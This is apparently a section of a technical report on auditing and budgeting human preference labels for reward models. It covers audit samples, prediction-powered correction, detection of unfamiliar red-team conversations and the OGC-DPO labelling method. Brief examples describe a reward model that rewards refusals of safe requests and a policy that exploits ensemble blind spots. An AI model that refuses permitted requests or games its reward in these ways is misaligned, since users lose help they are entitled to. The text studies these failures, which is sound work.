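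Agreement figures also depend on which annotations a project keeps. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues kept the three annotations that agreed best out of up to five. This alone raised the agreement score for helpfulness from 0.71 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) instead measured agreement on which of two responses was better, and got 0.39 for HelpSteer2 and 0.27 for MultiPref. Some of the drop from HelpSteer2's helpfulness score to 0.39 is expected, because a difference between two ratings contains the errors of both.

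A developer can split the annotators into two groups to avoid a ceiling that fits the noise in its own annotations. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) does this for labels of emotion in text, using one group's labels to determine the ceiling and the other's to test both the ceiling and the model. If the model scores above the ceiling by more than the margin of error, the paper treats that as a warning of a mistake, such as test labels that leaked into training.

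It is harder to predict which individual pairs people will agree on. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) held back one annotator's judgment in HelpSteer3 and checked whether the others' strength of preference predicted it. Agreement with the held-back annotator was only 3.65 percentage points higher when the others' preference was strong than when it was weak. A strong stated preference is therefore a poor substitute for asking another person.

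### The audit sample

To measure how accurate the imputed labels are on the target pairs, the developer needs an audit sample, which is a random sample of those pairs that people label under the source instructions. Tests on other datasets can't measure this accuracy. The developer shouldn't use the audit labels to train the reward model or set its thresholds, because the measured accuracy would then be too high.

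If the reward model matches a share a of n audited labels, the 95% interval is about

a ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

With 400 labels and 70% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is ±4.5 percentage points. Halving it would take 1,600 labels. The size of the target set hardly matters, so 400 labels are about as informative for 44,000 red-team pairs as for 4 million.

A reward model that agrees with human labels on 70% of pairs overall can still fail seriously on one type of pair. Suppose that in 10% of pairs, one response refuses a safe request. The model could be right on only 25% of these refusal pairs and 75% of the others, and its average would still be 70%. A random sample of 400 pairs would contain about 40 refusal pairs. The confidence interval for accuracy on those 40 would be about ±13 points, which is narrow enough to reveal this failure but too wide to detect a milder one.

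The developer can fix this by sampling each important group separately. With 300 labels from each of these two groups, the interval for each group's accuracy is ±4.9 points. A simple random sample would need about 3,000 labels to estimate the smaller group's accuracy this precisely. The developer can then calculate the overall accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the target pairs, which here gives 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 25% = 70%.

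The developer has to choose the groups before seeing the results. Among twenty arbitrary groups, one or two will probably look bad by chance.

### Correcting a rate with audited pairs

An audit can also correct statistics calculated from the completed table. Suppose people have labelled every red-team pair for harmlessness and a reward model has imputed the helpfulness labels. In the completed table, the two criteria conflict in 46% of pairs. On 400 audited pairs, the conflict rate is 45% with the imputed helpfulness labels but 33% with human ones.

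The imputed labels overstate the rate by 12 percentage points on the audited pairs. Because those pairs are a random sample, the imputed labels probably overstate the rate by about the same amount across all pairs, so the corrected estimate is 46% − 12 points = 34%.

To see why this works, let Z be 1 if people's labels conflict on a pair and 0 otherwise, and let f be the same thing according to the imputed labels. Then

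average of Z = average of f + average of (Z − f)

The developer can calculate the first average on the right from all the pairs and estimate the second from the audited pairs. This is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. If the audit sample is random, the resulting estimate is unbiased even when the imputed labels are poor.

Bad imputed labels still make the estimate less precise. Frankel and colleagues describe a more general form with an adjustable weight λ:

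estimate = audited rate + λ × (imputed rate on all pairs − imputed rate on audited pairs)

The estimate is the audited 33% when λ = 0 and 33% + (46% − 45%) = 34% when λ = 1. The best λ depends on how strongly the imputed conflicts correlate with the real ones. The next table shows the 95% intervals for two cases that both fit the example, assuming the target set is large enough to add almost no error.

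| Share of pairs where the imputed conflict status is wrong | Audit only (λ = 0) | Full correction (λ = 1) | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | ±4.6 points | ±4.2 points | ±3.7 points (λ = 0.57) |
| 30% | ±4.6 points | ±5.2 points | ±4.2 points (λ = 0.37) |

In the second case, the full correction is worse than ignoring the imputed labels. With the best λ, the imputed labels make 400 human labels as useful as about 630 in the first case and 470 in the second. More imputed labels would not help further. Frankel and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to unbiased corrections of training steps. Unless the human and imputed labels are perfectly correlated in their effect, the remaining variance shrinks only as the number of human labels grows.

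The correction applies only to the overall conflict rate, so the developer still doesn't know which conflicts are false. Correcting the rate to 34% also doesn't repair a policy that has already trained on the original table.

#### When the audited pairs come from elsewhere

Sometimes the only human labels available belong to responses from a different language model. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) estimates the bias of AI labels on human-labelled pairs and subtracts its effect from the DPO loss. To allow for the different responses, it multiplies each human-labelled pair by

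w = [π_target(A | x) / π_audit(A | x)] × [π_target(B | x) / π_audit(B | x)]

where π_target and π_audit are the probabilities that the two models give to each response. If the target model is twice as likely to write A and three times as likely to write B, the pair counts six times.

These weights can become unmanageable for long responses. If the target model gives each of 200 words a probability 5% higher than the audited model does, the ratio for that response is about 17,000, and a handful of pairs would determine the whole correction. The weights also don't adjust for different prompts, and they can't account for responses that the audited model never writes. It is usually better to collect a few hundred labels on the real target pairs.

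### Dividing a labelling budget

A uniform random audit is as likely to select a pair where the reward model is reliable as one where it often fails. A developer can get a more precise estimate by selecting more of the difficult pairs, as long as every pair has some chance of selection and each label's weight is inversely proportional to that chance.

Suppose imputed conflicts are wrong in 5% of one half of the pairs and 40% of the other half, with errors in both directions equally common. The best split gives each half human labels in proportion to the square root of its error rate, so 104 of 400 labels go to the first half and 296 to the second. This split needs about 19% fewer labels than a uniform sample to reach the same precision. The developer first needs a small pilot sample to estimate the error rates.

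Chae, Nwankwo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records*, use this idea to estimate the effects of decisions from written records. They label a small batch, estimate where further labels would reduce the error most, and sample the rest with higher probability there. On human votes from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbot responses, their method needed 37–48% fewer human labels than random selection to reach the same precision.

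Those savings came at budgets of 30–50% of full annotation. An audit of 400 red-team pairs covers less than 1% of the set, and a pilot would use many of those pairs, so the savings could be smaller.

The same paper shows why a rare category deserves extra labels. Its main data are notes by outreach workers about homeless clients. Experts found a milestone towards housing in 4.6% of notes, while an off-the-shelf language model found one in only about 1%. Training the model on expert labels removed that gap. A reward model that seldom recognises a rare kind of helpful answer would cause a similar problem, with little effect on overall accuracy.

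#### Buying different kinds of label

In Dong and colleagues' budget problem, comparing two AI-generated answers costs 1 unit. A correct answer costs ρ units and also settles the comparison. With ρ = 5 and a budget of 1,000, a researcher could buy 200 correct answers, or 100 correct answers and 500 comparisons.

One method uses an initial labelled set to estimate how much each option would reduce the variance of the final estimate, then sets the probability of buying each option accordingly. Some correct answers are provably always necessary, because without them the estimate doesn't converge on the truth. Comparisons are worth buying only if they provide enough information for their price.

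Dong and colleagues demonstrated this on ratings of the politeness of online requests, with GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model supplying the cheap answers. They derived the comparisons from existing human scores, by checking which model's answer was closer to the human score, rather than asking people to compare the answers. The experiment therefore leaves out the mistakes people would make in comparing.

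When preference labels have only two values, there is little difference between judging which of two reward models is right and labeling the pair directly. If the models disagree about which response is more helpful, choosing the correct model also gives the helpfulness label. Asking which model is closer is more relevant to ratings like HelpSteer's, where an annotator can say that 3 is closer than 1 without settling on an exact score.

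### Recognising unfamiliar pairs

Before paying for any labels, a developer can look for target pairs that differ from the source pairs. One sign that a pair differs is disagreement among several reward models trained on different samples of the source data, as in multiple imputation.

Agreement among the models in an ensemble is less informative than disagreement. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that ensembles improve robustness when the data change but still leave blind spots that a policy can exploit. If all the source pairs come from red-teaming, every model in the ensemble may learn to favour refusals and confidently prefer them even when the prompt asks for a recipe.

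Another sign is distance in activation space, the space of internal representations inside a language model. Anthropic's researchers tested this on their helpfulness and red-team conversations. They took the activations v from one layer of the model and calculated their average μ and covariance matrix Σ over helpfulness conversations. The Mahalanobis distance of a new conversation is

(v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ)

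which takes account of how features usually vary together. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A conversation one unit above average on both has a distance of about 1. If it is one unit above on the first and one unit below on the second, the distance is 20, although neither value is unusual on its own. The researchers subtracted the distance calculated without the correlations, which is 2 in both cases, so that the score emphasises unusual combinations.

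This detector ranked a random red-team conversation above a random helpfulness one about 85% of the time (an AUROC of 0.85), or 94% of the time after ten harmful examples. With those ten, even a model with 13 million parameters reached an AUROC of 0.86, about the same as a model 4,000 times larger without the examples.

An AUROC of 0.85 still leaves many errors. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that flags 10% of helpfulness conversations would catch only 57% of red-team ones. With an AUROC of 0.94, it would catch 82%.

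These detectors flag unfamiliar conversations, but some of those are easy to label. A reward model may correctly prefer a clear answer to gibberish on a subject it has never seen. It can also misjudge a familiar-looking pair if the two responses differ in an unfamiliar way. For imputation, it may therefore be more useful to measure how far the difference between the two responses' representations is from the differences in the training data. Either score is better for choosing which pairs to audit than for estimating accuracy.

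### OGC-DPO

Imputed labels can also help a developer decide which human labels to buy. Vu and colleagues' method, OGC-DPO, uses rough predictions for each criterion to guide the purchases but trains the policy only on purchased labels, so a wrong prediction can waste part of the budget but never becomes a training label.

For every query, meaning a combination of a pair and a criterion, the method compares two probabilities that response A is better. One, q, comes from the policy's own implicit reward, and the other, p, comes from a small predictor trained on the labels bought so far for that criterion. The score is

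|q − p| × novelty

The first factor estimates how much the label would change the policy. Suppose the policy gives A an 80% chance, the helpfulness predictor gives it 75% and the harmlessness predictor gives it 20%. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.60, so the harmlessness label scores far higher on this factor. If the policy and a predictor both give A a 50% chance, the score is zero, even though the label is as uncertain as it can be.

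Novelty measures how much the policy change from a new label would differ from the changes produced by labels already collected for the same criterion. It uses the same kind of distance as the detector for unfamiliar conversations, applied to training gradients. After collecting ten labels that push the policy in exactly the same direction with gaps of 0.6, novelty in that direction falls from 1 to 0.47. The method recalculates the scores after each choice, so it doesn't fill the batch with near-duplicates.

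#### The experiment

In each of six rounds, the policy generated three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 3,000 candidate pairs. Every method could collect 300 labels per round, or 1,800 in total. OGC-DPO chose its first 300 at random because there were no labels yet to train its predictors on.

Vu and colleagues tested three language models with prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF (two criteria), UltraFeedback (four) and HelpSteer (five). The table shows the policies' average reward across the criteria for OGC-DPO and for random label purchases. The rewards for PKU-SafeRLHF are on a different scale from those for the other two datasets.

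| Policy | PKU-SafeRLHF, random | PKU-SafeRLHF, OGC-DPO | UltraFeedback, random | UltraFeedback, OGC-DPO | HelpSteer, random | HelpSteer, OGC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.37 | 10.72 | 79.69 | 80.01 | 69.46 | 69.55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.27 | 8.71 | 78.05 | 78.70 | 69.38 | 69.67 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9.42 | 9.66 | 75.22 | 75.46 | 67.86 | 67.97 |

OGC-DPO had the highest average reward in all nine settings, but its lead on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer was small. For Qwen on HelpSteer, the lead of 0.09 was smaller than the variation between evaluation runs. The method did best on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the criteria conflict most. On that dataset, GPT-4o, which was not used for labelling, preferred the trained Llama policy to the original in 76.4% of comparisons, compared with 66.5% when the human labels to collect were chosen at random.

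Two earlier methods for choosing labels, ActiveDPO and APO, achieved lower average reward on PKU-SafeRLHF than choosing labels at random. Both required labels on every criterion for each chosen pair, so they covered only 150 pairs per round, while the random method could cover 300. Spreading single labels over more pairs may account for a large part of the benefit.

That advantage depends on what each label costs. Vu and colleagues treat every label as equally expensive, but an annotator who has already read a pair can judge it on a second criterion quickly. If reading a pair takes four minutes and each judgment takes one, collecting 300 labels takes 1,500 minutes when each label comes from a different pair, but only 900 minutes when annotators label 150 pairs on both criteria.

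#### Conflicts among the purchased pairs

Conflicts made up 50–60% of the pairs that OGC-DPO selected on PKU-SafeRLHF, 29–44% on UltraFeedback and 58–80% on HelpSteer. This is a side effect of the method. When two predictors favour different responses, the policy can't match both, so at least one of the gaps stays large.

Vu and colleagues then excluded conflicting pairs and used the same labeling budget on other pairs. Average reward fell in all nine settings, most clearly for Qwen and Llama on PKU-SafeRLHF. This is evidence against the filters that keep only pairs on which the criteria agree, at least when the developer can choose which conflicts to label.

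Many of the conflicts are trivial, though, because a pair counts as a conflict if any two criteria favour different responses, even slightly. With five unrelated criteria, 94% of pairs would be conflicts by chance, so the high share on HelpSteer isn't evidence of serious trade-offs. Vu and colleagues give an example of two nearly identical refusals, where one scores 0.25 higher on helpfulness and the other scores 2.69 higher on harmlessness. In a more useful conflict, one response refuses to help with a phishing site but offers guidance on collecting data legitimately, and the other only refuses. The first scores 16.87 higher on helpfulness and 6.19 lower on harmlessness.

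All the labels in this experiment came from models rather than people. The reward and cost models released with Safe RLHF labeled PKU-SafeRLHF, and ArmoRM labeled the other two datasets. The same models then scored the trained policies, so the average rewards measure how efficiently each method learned those models' preferences. Careful selection might have less of an advantage with human labels, because they are inconsistent.

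A developer who uses OGC-DPO still needs a separate audit sample. After the first round, the method always selects the highest-scoring queries, so most pairs cannot be selected and weighting cannot make the purchased labels representative.
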